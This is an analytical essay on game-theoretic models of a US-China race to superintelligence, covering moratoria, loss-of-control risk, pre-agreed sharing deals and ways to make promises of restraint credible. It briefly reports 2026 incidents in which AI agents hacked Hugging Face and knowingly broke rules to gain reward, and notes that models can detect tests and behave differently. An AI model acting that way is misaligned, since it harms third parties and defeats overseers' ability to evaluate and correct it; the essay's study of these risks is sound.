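*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. In this game, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still beat a rival that races, which makes restraint more attractive than in the simple game. At a 15% risk, holding back in the simple game is the best reply to a rival who holds back only if *L* exceeds 2.3. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, the paper's formulas lower that threshold to about 1.6, and pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races once *L* exceeds about 8.9.

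Greater uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as being about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one side always wins in the formulas, and uncertainty only reduces how much speed affects which side wins.

When one rival is ahead, it may be willing to pause while the other keeps racing. At the lower level of uncertainty, a leader that would win 88% of the time if both sides acted alike pauses once *L* exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it joins the pause only if *L* exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the loser could expect half the value of winning instead of nothing, the laggard's threshold would fall to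 about 1.3. A leader that wants a pause therefore has a practical reason to offer its rival a share of the gains.

The case for a moratorium also depends on the model's assumptions that a pause removes all the danger and that one side still wins afterwards. Such a pause is closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a lasting ban. If holding back left a 5% risk in the simple game, the threshold for *L* would rise from 2.3 to 3.75. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

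Advocates of an American race to superintelligence say that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this power is also a reason not to race, because a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if nobody controlled it. The system would probably have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of its competitors, leaving little time to develop new methods of control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

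Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival. Winning the race then leaves a state not much safer than if nobody had raced, so racing against a rival who holds back is a mistake even when *s* is small. But they also treat domination by a rival as equivalent to destruction, so a state that expects its rival to race has little to lose by racing too. Together, these assumptions produce a trust dilemma at almost any level of risk. A government that valued dominance for its own sake could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

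Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. This does not follow in general, because weak verification is enough only if a state would lose substantially by cheating on a restrained rival. At *s* = 0.26 in the simple game, mutual restraint is better than a mutual race by 0.68, but a state loses only 0.02 by cheating on a restrained rival, so it needs 80% confidence that its rival will hold back.

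Two RAND models are less optimistic. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence, and that each can speed up by spending less on reducing risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk, the countries tend to speed up. If the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but both may still race.

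*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, since repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. The threat of punishment would be weak, however, in any race where the winner might become too strong to punish. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers from misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

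### Is anyone racing yet?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. Their argument, which has no formal model, bears on which outcome of the assurance game is more likely. In their view, China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. The United States has also acted inconsistently, loosening its restrictions on some advanced chips.

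If China would hold back as long as it expected the United States to do the same, American talk of winning could start a race by convincing China that it has to compete. However, the absence of an obvious race is weak evidence of restraint. A country that is behind in chips may look relaxed because it cannot go any faster, and a secret project would be hard to see.

Rendall and colleagues also want the United States to share research on making AI safe, because no state benefits when its rival loses control. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In a race already under way, cutting *s* from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the combined risk from 51% to 19%. But if both sides had been holding back at 0.3, the same cut would make racing attractive again and raise the risk from zero to 19%.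 Partial progress on safety is therefore most useful when the countries also agree not to use all of it to go faster.

### When leaders disagree about the risk

All these arguments for restraint hold only if both governments take the danger seriously. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same information and perceive the same risks. Roussel and colleagues leave differences in belief for future work. If the governments' beliefs differ, one sceptical leader can be enough to start a race.

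Suppose *L* = 1 for both governments, but one thinks *s* is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.05. The sceptic values racing against a restrained rival at 0.9 and mutual restraint at 0.5, so it races. The worried government would prefer mutual restraint, but once it knows that the sceptic will race, its best reply is to race too, despite expecting a 51% chance of disaster. If it thought *s* was 0.4, it would hold back, but the sceptic would still race.

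The sceptic could be right about the facts available today, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no record of failures from which to calculate *s*. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. At 10%, holding back is the best reply to a rival's restraint only if *L* is above 4, and at 5%, only if *L* is above 9. Two leaders could therefore accept the same estimate and still choose differently, because one considers human extinction far worse than defeat and the other does not. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

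Such a gamble can look reasonable. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10%.

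A rival's warning may not persuade a government that doubts the risk of losing control. Leading and trailing states both want their rivals to slow down, so both have a motive to exaggerate the danger. Evidence that neither government produced is more persuasive, especially if both can see it.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Such evidence appeared in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident on August 26. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports, along with an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

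Companies train these systems partly by rewarding them for good results. The reward is a stand-in for what people want, as Rendall and colleagues explain, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain it. A superintelligence trained the same way could do this too, which is a reason for a leader to raise their estimate of *s*. How far to raise it depends on what the leader believed before.

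For example, suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is hard to control (*s* = 0.5) and a 90% chance that it is easy (*s* = 0.02). The leader's overall estimate is about 7%. If incidents like these are three times as likely when control is hard, seeing them raises the chance that it is hard to 25% and the overall estimate to 14%. This would change the decision of a leader with *L* = 5, whose threshold is just over 8%, but not that of a leader with *L* = 1, whose threshold is 25%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the incidents matter most to leaders who already regard loss of control as much worse than defeat.

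A sceptic can point out that loss of control means something irreversible, whereas people could still investigate the Hugging Face attack and publish their findings. Breaking a rule to gain a reward is also different from seeking power in general. And nobody can use these incidents to calculate the risk from a system far more capable than its makers.

The difference between chasing a reward and seeking power is less reassuring than it looks. Rendall and colleagues are mainly worried that a superintelligence could harm people as a by-product of some other goal, which it could do without wanting power for its own sake. They also note that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good test results after the incidents would therefore lower *s* less than if the models could not recognise a test.

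So far the incidents have not visibly changed President Trump's view of what winning the AI race is worth. In mid-September, less than three weeks after OpenAI and METR published their reports, he was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. Beijing could read a failure at an American company as evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands, which is a reason for mutual restraint. But it could also conclude that American developers are careless, that a Chinese project would be safer, and that China should therefore try to build superintelligence first.

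## Agreeing on shares before anyone knows who will lead

A government may join a race mainly because it fears ending up with nothing if its rival wins. Rivals could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance that the winner will give the loser a share. Both have a reason to sign while either could still lose, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain by sharing.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Elsewhere they argue that, for the stronger side, 80% of a very large total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The two sides could therefore agree that a leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 80% and a laggard with a 20% chance gets 20%. Each side's expected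 share stays the same, but both are protected from total defeat, as in mutual insurance. They have to agree before the winner is known, because the winner would no longer need that protection.

The deal has to be attractive enough for both sides to sign. Whether the winner would then keep its promise is a separate problem.

### What the gamble is worth

The most detailed model of such a deal is in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for an intelligence explosion. In the model, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it.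 The country with 1 unit therefore has a utility of 0, and the one with 10,000 has a utility of 4.

At even odds, racing has an average utility of 2, the same as the utility of 100 units. So 100 units is each side's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount it values as highly as the gamble of racing. Giving each side 100 units uses only 200 of the 10,000, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. Any split that gives each side more than 1% is better for both than racing, and an equal split gives each side 50 times its certainty equivalent.

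If one side has a chance *p* of winning, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) and its rival's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Laggard's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
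| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As long as there is any doubt about who will win, there is some deal that both sides would accept. But if the leader has a 99% chance of winning, it will not accept less than 91% of the total, while the laggard would accept almost any share.

### Why the leader may want to wait

On average, the surplus shrinks as time passes. It can still grow if the leader loses ground, because it is largest at even odds. Suppose both sides agree that the leader's chance is 0.90. They cannot expect it to rise, or they would already have put it higher. If it is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95 tomorrow, the surplus will be either 7,484 or 3,688, an average of 5,586, compared with 6,016 today. The average falls because a step towards certainty always reduces the surplus by more than an equal step towards even odds increases it.

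The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides split the surplus evenly whenever they sign, the leader gets 6,989 units by signing today and the laggard gets 3,011. If they sign tomorrow, the leader gets either 6,254 or 8,154. Even allowing for its dislike of risk, the leader values that gamble at 7,141 units, so it waits. The laggard values waiting at only 2,630 units.

These two values add up to 9,771, less than the 10,000 units available today. The laggard can therefore offer a side payment that raises the leader's share to 7,250 and leaves 2,750 for itself, and both do better than by waiting. Forethought argues that such a payment is always possible, so both sides should want to settle early whatever the odds.

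In this example, however, settling early gains only 229 units, or about 2% of the total, because both sides expect to sign tomorrow anyway and waiting only makes the terms less certain. The loss is much larger if the delay lasts until one side has won. A leader that is sure it can always sign later has little reason to hurry and may not notice when the last chance has passed. The laggard has much more to fear from such a mistake.

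### How much depends on the dislike of risk

Logarithmic utility makes these countries very cautious. If they instead value resources by the square root, 10,000 units are worth 100 and 1 unit is worth 1. At even odds the average is 50.5, the value of a guaranteed 2,550 units. The surplus is then about 4,900, half of what it was with logarithmic utility. If utility is linear, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last, each side's certainty equivalent is about 5,000 and the surplus disappears.

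A government that cares mostly about coming first could be risk-seeking. If each side's utility rises with the square of its resources, each would demand at least 7,071 units to give up an even chance of winning all 10,000. No split of 10,000 units can give both sides that much.

A deal is possible even if only one side is risk-averse. If the United States has linear utility and China has logarithmic utility, the surplus at even odds is again about 4,900 units. Every acceptable split gives the United States more than half, because China would accept a smaller share to avoid the gamble and the United States is indifferent to risk. Each government therefore has a reason to hide how much it fears losing.

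A deal can also create a surplus by avoiding the damage of conflict, even if neither side is risk-averse, as in Fearon's model. If utility is linear and a race would destroy 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the surplus is 1,000 whatever each side's odds of winning. It disappears only when the leader becomes strong enough to win without the damage. Avoiding the damage is therefore a reason to make a deal at some point before then, but the argument that every delay is harmful depends on risk aversion.

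The surplus from an early deal also depends heavily on what the loser would keep. If Fearon is right that a trailing nuclear power would stay too dangerous to invade, the loser would keep far more than 1 unit. Suppose it kept 1,000 and the winner got 9,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side's certainty equivalent would be 3,000 units, and the surplus would fall to 4,000. An early deal is most valuable if AI can give one country everything, but that is also when the winner could most easily break the deal.

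### Would governments see it this way?

A country with logarithmic utility would accept an equal split even if it had a 92% chance of dominating the world. Few governments seem likely to accept one at those odds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume even more caution than this. On the standard index of risk aversion, linear utility scores 0, the square root 0.5 and the logarithm 1, while the guidelines use 1.4. In Forethought's example, an index of 1.4 gives a certainty equivalent of about 5 units, so a country would give up about half of what it has today to avoid an even chance of ruling the world or being left with almost nothing. The guidelines are meant for changes in people's incomes, though, and a state's attitude to power may be quite different.

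The prospect of abundance could make governments more willing to share. In Forethought's example, 1% of the total is ten times what each country has now. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a smaller fraction of an enormous total could be worth more than a country should expect to get by trying to win. This argument is convincing for a government that wants prosperity or survival, but much less so for one that wants to stay ahead, because its rival would also grow richer. A president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything will value half of the gains at less than half a victory. Countries may therefore find it easiest to agree to guarantee the loser's survival, for instance by promising to respect its territory and government, and to add a modest share of resources.

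Governments seem to insure themselves in ordinary diplomacy. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested this idea on a random sample of agreements from the four main areas of international relations. It found that states were more likely to limit how long an agreement lasted when the future was more uncertain and when they were more averse to risk. This supports Forethought's assumption about caution, but it also suggests that cautious governments facing great uncertainty prefer agreements that expire, unlike a permanent division of the world's resources.

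Research on environmental treaties offers some further support. *International environmental agreements under uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2012) describes an earlier result by Na and Shin that a "veil of uncertainty" can help countries form agreements that hold without outside enforcement. Later papers reached the same conclusion, and Finus and Pintassilgo examined how general it is. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because no country can win at climate policy and then stop needing the others.

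Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but they don't have to agree exactly. With logarithmic utility, if the United States and China each think they have a 90% chance of winning, each demands 3,981 units, which leaves 2,038 over. A deal becomes impossible only if both are more than about 92% confident of winning. With square-root utility the limit is about 70%, and with linear utility any shared overconfidence prevents a deal, unless conflict itself causes losses.

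Disagreement about how the odds will change could be more harmful. American officials may expect their lead in chips to grow, while Chinese officials may expect the spread of AI through the economy to favour China. If each side expects its odds to improve, both will prefer to wait. Someone who doubts that AI will ever give anyone a decisive advantage will not want to insure against one at all. An offer to share may also make the other side suspicious, since the country making it might know something bad about its own prospects.

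### A partial veil of ignorance

Early deals resemble a thought experiment in political philosophy, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) showed that if such people maximise their expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the largest weighted sum of everyone's utility. The philosopher John Rawls (1971) argued that they would instead make the worst position as good as possible. In Forethought's example, both rules lead to an equal split when the odds of winning are even and everyone's utility has equal weight. Once the winner is known, the terms depend on what each side can threaten and what it would get without a deal, and the total benefit could be much lower.

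Forethought calls the analogy to a veil of ignorance imperfect because the veil is only partial, since the United States and China know their own chips, companies and armies. A deal made before anyone has won can therefore still reflect who is ahead. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, an even split of the surplus would give it 70% of the resources. Nash's rule, applied to the two sides' utilities, would give it 88%, because the laggard has so much to lose that it accepts a small share.

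Uncertainty about who will lead also protects only countries with some chance of winning. A country with no prospect of building superintelligence can't offer to share a possible victory in exchange for protection, so it needs other leverage, such as control over part of the chip supply. Forethought's broader argument for early deals is that two powerful systems would leave more room for comparison, competition and different moral views than a single one. That would be better than rule by one government, but a deal between the United States and China could still exclude most of the world's people, who live in neither country.

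The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to protect their chance of gaining it.

### Deciding too early

The main objection to early deals is that people would be making some of the most important decisions in history before they understood them. Societies do not let children marry, borrow money or sign long-term employment contracts, partly because children do not fully understand what they would be giving up. Governments might likewise not understand what they were giving up if they bargained over resources whose uses nobody has yet imagined.

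Insurance always leaves one side worse off in hindsight, but that alone is not a reason to forbid it. A homeowner whose house never burns down was not wrong to pay premiums. The more serious problem is a deal that was unwise even given what the parties knew. For instance, a government might give up most of its future claims because its officials underestimated what superintelligence could produce. It might also lock in a division that suited two particular regimes but not the countries their citizens would later want.

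Early deals between individuals raise the same problem. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each receive either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, depending on how large the economy becomes. Annie is indifferent to risk. Bob values resources by their logarithm, so he considers his gamble only as good as a guaranteed 31.6 units. If Bob pays Annie 30 units in the rich outcome and she pays him 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66 and his guaranteed equivalent rises to 35.5. Both are better off, provided Bob understands what 30 units would have meant to him.

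Many people may sell their shares too cheaply. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers representing an equal share of national wealth. According to Forethought, most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, because they were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. The same could happen if a government gave its citizens claims on the resources that AI makes available. The harm would be worse if AI had also taken over most paid work, because people who sold too cheaply could not earn the money back.

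Banning early deals would not solve this. In most common-law countries, people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist, so they would have difficulty selling such a claim before the government confirmed it. The danger begins once they can sell. Russians sold their vouchers after receiving them, when the shares already existed but few people could judge their value. Waiting to sell would protect people only if they learned what their claims were worth before they needed the cash.

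### Caps, voiding rules and staged terms

Forethought proposes several safeguards, including a test that would allow only people who understand a deal to enter it. But the test would be controversial and would exclude many people who could have benefited. A simpler safeguard is to cap the share of future resources that anyone can commit early, for example at 10%.

Even with a low cap on how much each side can promise to share, a deal can provide much of the possible benefit. Suppose the United States and China each promise to hand over 10% of whatever they win. The winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000. If each side is equally likely to win and has logarithmic utility, its prospects are worth about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an equal split. Sharing 10% therefore provides almost 60% of the benefit of an equal split, and the proportion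 is about the same with square-root utility. Each side would also be less tempted to break a small commitment. But the winner would still get nine times as much as the loser, which may be enough to let it ignore the agreement. For individuals, a 10% cap limits the damage from a foolish sale but doesn't make the price fair.

Voiding rules would cancel a deal if one side had badly misjudged it. Courts already cancel contracts in cases of duress, serious mistakes or grossly unfair terms, and Forethought suggests that the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether their deal had been ill-conceived. It would be hard to tell real misjudgement from ordinary regret, since any side that did badly out of a deal would like to claim it had misjudged. In a deal between great powers, the winner would have to give up a share of its gains, so it would look for an excuse to back out, and a generous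 voiding rule would provide one.

International law sets strict conditions for leaving a treaty because circumstances have changed. According to GovAI's *Stable Agreements*, a report on legal tools for agreements made before advanced AI, the change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties, remove an essential basis of their consent, and radically transform what they still have to do. GovAI reports that no state has ever relied on this rule successfully in court. The rule would be even less useful for a treaty on superintelligence, because the parties would have signed the treaty expecting such a change.

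Staged renegotiation avoids deciding everything at once. In Forethought's version, the first agreement would cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties would commit to negotiating the rest towards the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and this may have made the treaty possible. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) uses a formal model to show how states that are unsure who will gain from an agreement can keep it by renegotiating as they learn more. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) argues that real governments behave similarly, reopening investment treaties after learning new information about their consequences.

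Renegotiation can work against the strongest member. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States and its allies set up an international satellite network in 1964. The interim agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes but required it to convene new negotiations later. The final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share at 40%. The United States accepted this loss even though it had the best technology. It wanted the political credit for a shared system, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow American ones. The holder of a decisive advantage in AI might not need anything from others, and so might have less reason to accept a smaller share.

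The main weakness of staged terms is that one side may have pulled far ahead by the time talks resume. The new terms would then reflect its strength, and the weaker side would lose the insurance it signed up for. A duty to renegotiate does not prevent this, because, as some tribunals cited by GovAI have put it, "[a]n obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree". Both sides would also know the expiry date in advance and might race to be stronger by then, which could destroy the first agreement before it expired. And if most of the resources become available only after the first stage, an agreement limited to that stage insures the two sides against very little. The satellite talks took four years from the first conference to the final agreements' entry into force, and during an intelligence explosion the balance of power could change several times in that period.

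## Promises that could bind a future winner

An agreement to share the gains from AI protects the loser only if the winner keeps its word after becoming too strong to punish. But a trailing country first needs to know that the leader will let it survive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise this. It defines *restraint* as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even with AI systems that would make doing so easy.

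The promise would serve the United States too, by making a preventive attack less likely. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. A believable promise would also have to cover American companies. When DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

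### Why an ordinary promise is not enough

Countries keep agreements partly because breaking them leads to sanctions, lost trade and a bad reputation. A country with a decisive strategic advantage might not care about these penalties, since it could do without its trading partners and stop anyone from retaliating. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*: a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with what the winner could later gain.

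The *type shift problem* is that intentions can change. A promise the American government makes in 2026 may have to bind whoever wins the 2028 presidential election. Leaders who stay in office may also become more ambitious as domination gets easier. Their past conduct is a poor guide to how they would act, because no leader has ever held that much power.

A fairly small chance of such a change can cause a war. Suppose China would lose 10 units from a preventive war and 50 from American domination, and an attack would certainly prevent domination. In Patell and Guest's model, China attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance (10/50) that the United States will dominate it. Even if evidence fully convinced China of the current president's good intentions, it could still attack because it sees a 25% chance of an aggressive successor. A penalty severe enough to deter any president would solve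 this problem.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can make its words more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification from the political scientist Kai Quek, who separates costs by when the state pays them and whether its later behaviour makes any difference. The state that makes the promise always pays:

| Signal | Example | When the state pays | Can an aggressive state imitate it and still gain? |
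|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes, unless the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now on AI that respects other countries' sovereignty | Now, whatever it does later | Yes |
| Instalment cost | A commitment to keep funding that research | Later, whatever it does | Yes |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that it gets back if it shows restraint | Now, with a refund for good behaviour | Yes, unless the deposit is at least as large as the gain from domination |

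Sunk costs can help a country make a threat believable, because a country that doesn't care much about a dispute will not pay to mobilise its army. They don't make a promise of restraint believable, because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding a war now than a restrained one does, so it would be willing to pay them too.

For example, suppose the United States will gain a decisive advantage unless China attacks first. A war now would cost the United States 10. Domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. China will attack unless the United States makes a visible payment that it can never recover. The American payoffs are:

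| Size of payment | Restrained state pays | Aggressive state pays | Either state refuses and faces war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −8 | 92 | −10 |
| 50 | −50 | 50 | −10 |
| 120 | −120 | −20 | −10 |

Restrained and aggressive governments would both pay 8, so China would learn nothing from that payment. Only an aggressive government would pay 50, so China should treat a payment of that size as a warning. Neither would pay 120, and there is no amount that only a restrained government would pay. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, and a dominant country could probably also stop paying them.

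Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they make domination less attractive. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from domination. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 60, it still comes out 40 ahead. If the penalty is 120, it loses 20 and does better by keeping its word. China still would not know whether the government was aggressive, but it could rely on the promise either way.

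A penalty can also reveal a government's intentions in one unusual case. An aggressive government might reject the penalty and use its advantage to fight now, because it fears that waiting would let its rival catch up. It would have to consider being overtaken worse than the war.

The penalty for breaking a public promise is unlikely to be enough by itself to bind a future winner. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments would object but might have no way to retaliate. A president might still want to keep the promise in order to lead a prosperous world rather than rule a hostile one, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough.

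### What law and diplomacy can add

Congress could make a broken promise more politically damaging at home by insisting that presidents consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation. The wording would matter greatly. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

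Secret operations create a bigger gap in oversight. Presidents normally have to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but in extraordinary circumstances they can tell only eight senior members of Congress, and the law also allows them to give notice later. Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions, reducing the secrecy around weapons that AI helps to invent, and appointing officials with a record of restraint.

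These measures would slow a president who generally obeyed the law. They would do less to stop one who controlled an overwhelming AI-run military, because Congress might then be as powerless as foreign governments. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also convince rivals that such weapons were close.

Private diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of a state's intentions, because they are easy to give and a state planning to dominate would offer them too. Regular talks can still help when intentions change, since each meeting provides some fresh evidence. They would also let American officials find out whether anyone believed their promises while there was still time to offer more.

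### Taking the option away

A government could try to make domination impossible rather than just discourage it. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. For AI, they would mean that American systems either lacked the ability to overpower another country or refused to use it, whoever gave the order.

A modest version would add respect for sovereignty to the model specifications in which developers set out how their systems should behave. The United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, so the principle would not be new. But training does not always make a model follow its specification, and the government could rewrite the document later.

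*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) develops a related idea, in which states build AI agents that comply with treaties. States could then make agreements that they would otherwise not trust each other to keep. Such agents would matter more if AI replaced soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an illegal order. However, lawyers would have to settle how an agent should interpret a treaty and when a state is responsible for what its agent does. If a government could tell its own agents what the treaty meant, other states would have little reason to trust its promise.

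A winner could break the promise in several ways even if its AI models reliably refused to help. Anyone with a copy of a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. To trust the promise, a rival would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection and that no secret model existed. Checks built into AI chips might help, but they could take several years to develop.

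People could also get around the guarantee by later turning a model's discoveries in physics or biology into weapons, even if the model refused to design weapons itself. Preventing this would mean giving up a lot of useful research.

A model could also help build a successor without these restrictions. To prevent that, each generation of models would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this could stop people from correcting mistakes in an AI system's goals, and that someone could use the same method to make a malicious rule permanent. The most durable guarantee against domination could therefore make loss of control more likely.

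### Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider three devices that would go well beyond normal security policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today and do not claim that it should, but the devices might become relevant if a preventive war seemed close.

#### Assets in escrow

In an *escrow* arrangement, a third party would hold valuable American assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the assets had a fixed return date, an aggressive government could wait until it got them back and then attack. AI chips avoid this problem because they can stay in another country indefinitely while Americans use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

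The deposit would have to be enormous. A deposit equal to a fifth of the American economy would shrink to 2% of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. The second idea seems weak, since a government willing to conquer its rivals would probably accept the loss of those treasures.

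Chips are a better deposit because the United States would also need them to dominate other countries. If most of those chips were abroad, losing them could end an attempt to do so. But the host would have great power over both the United States and China, and might be tempted to copy the models running there. Neither country would trust a host that was close to the other.

An aggressive U.S. government could also try to take the chips back by force. A host that saw an attack on China could destroy the chips immediately, so the United States would have to strike China and the host at once. That would be harder than attacking China alone, though perhaps not for a country with a decisive advantage.

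#### Weapons that work only in defence

*Active shields*, an idea Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure other countries only if they made up a large part of the US arsenal and those countries knew that the United States was not secretly building ordinary weapons as well.

The weapons would also need a reliable way to detect an attack. Their owner could fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fool. Limits based on location are simpler, because a missile's location is easier to determine than who started a war. But a missile that shut down whenever it entered Chinese airspace could not retaliate against China either, which would weaken deterrence.

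A country could also swap a restricted chip in a weapon for an ordinary one during a war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on chips that can prove or enforce how their owners use them, treats how to prevent this as an open question. Inspectors would have to check how the chip was connected without learning too much about the weapon.

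Even a perfect active shield could threaten a rival. Like the missile defences limited by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it would reassure the rival only if it left the rival's own deterrent intact.

#### Automatic degradation

Under *automatic degradation*, a country that launched a first strike would lose some of its own key assets without anyone having to decide to punish it. For example, a switch could cut power to its military data centres. The penalty could be temporary or permanent.

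The closest precedent is the "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Although the rule restored sanctions automatically, governments still had to enforce them.

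A physical switch would not depend on governments in the same way. This makes false alarms much more dangerous, because an enemy could forge evidence of an American attack to disable American defences just before attacking. An override would reduce that risk, but it would also let a country that really had attacked escape the penalty. A government could also build new systems without the switch. This would take time and money, and an agreement could treat it as a violation if someone noticed.

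### Arrangements that keep rivals level

Countries could instead try to stop anyone from gaining enough power to break an agreement with impunity. This would rely less on a winner's good intentions, but one successful secret project could still give someone that power.

#### Growth in step

Forethought describes an agreement in which the United States and China grow in proportion to each other, and each responds to small violations with limited retaliation. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single violation can be decisive, and both value future cooperation more than a quick gain from cheating.

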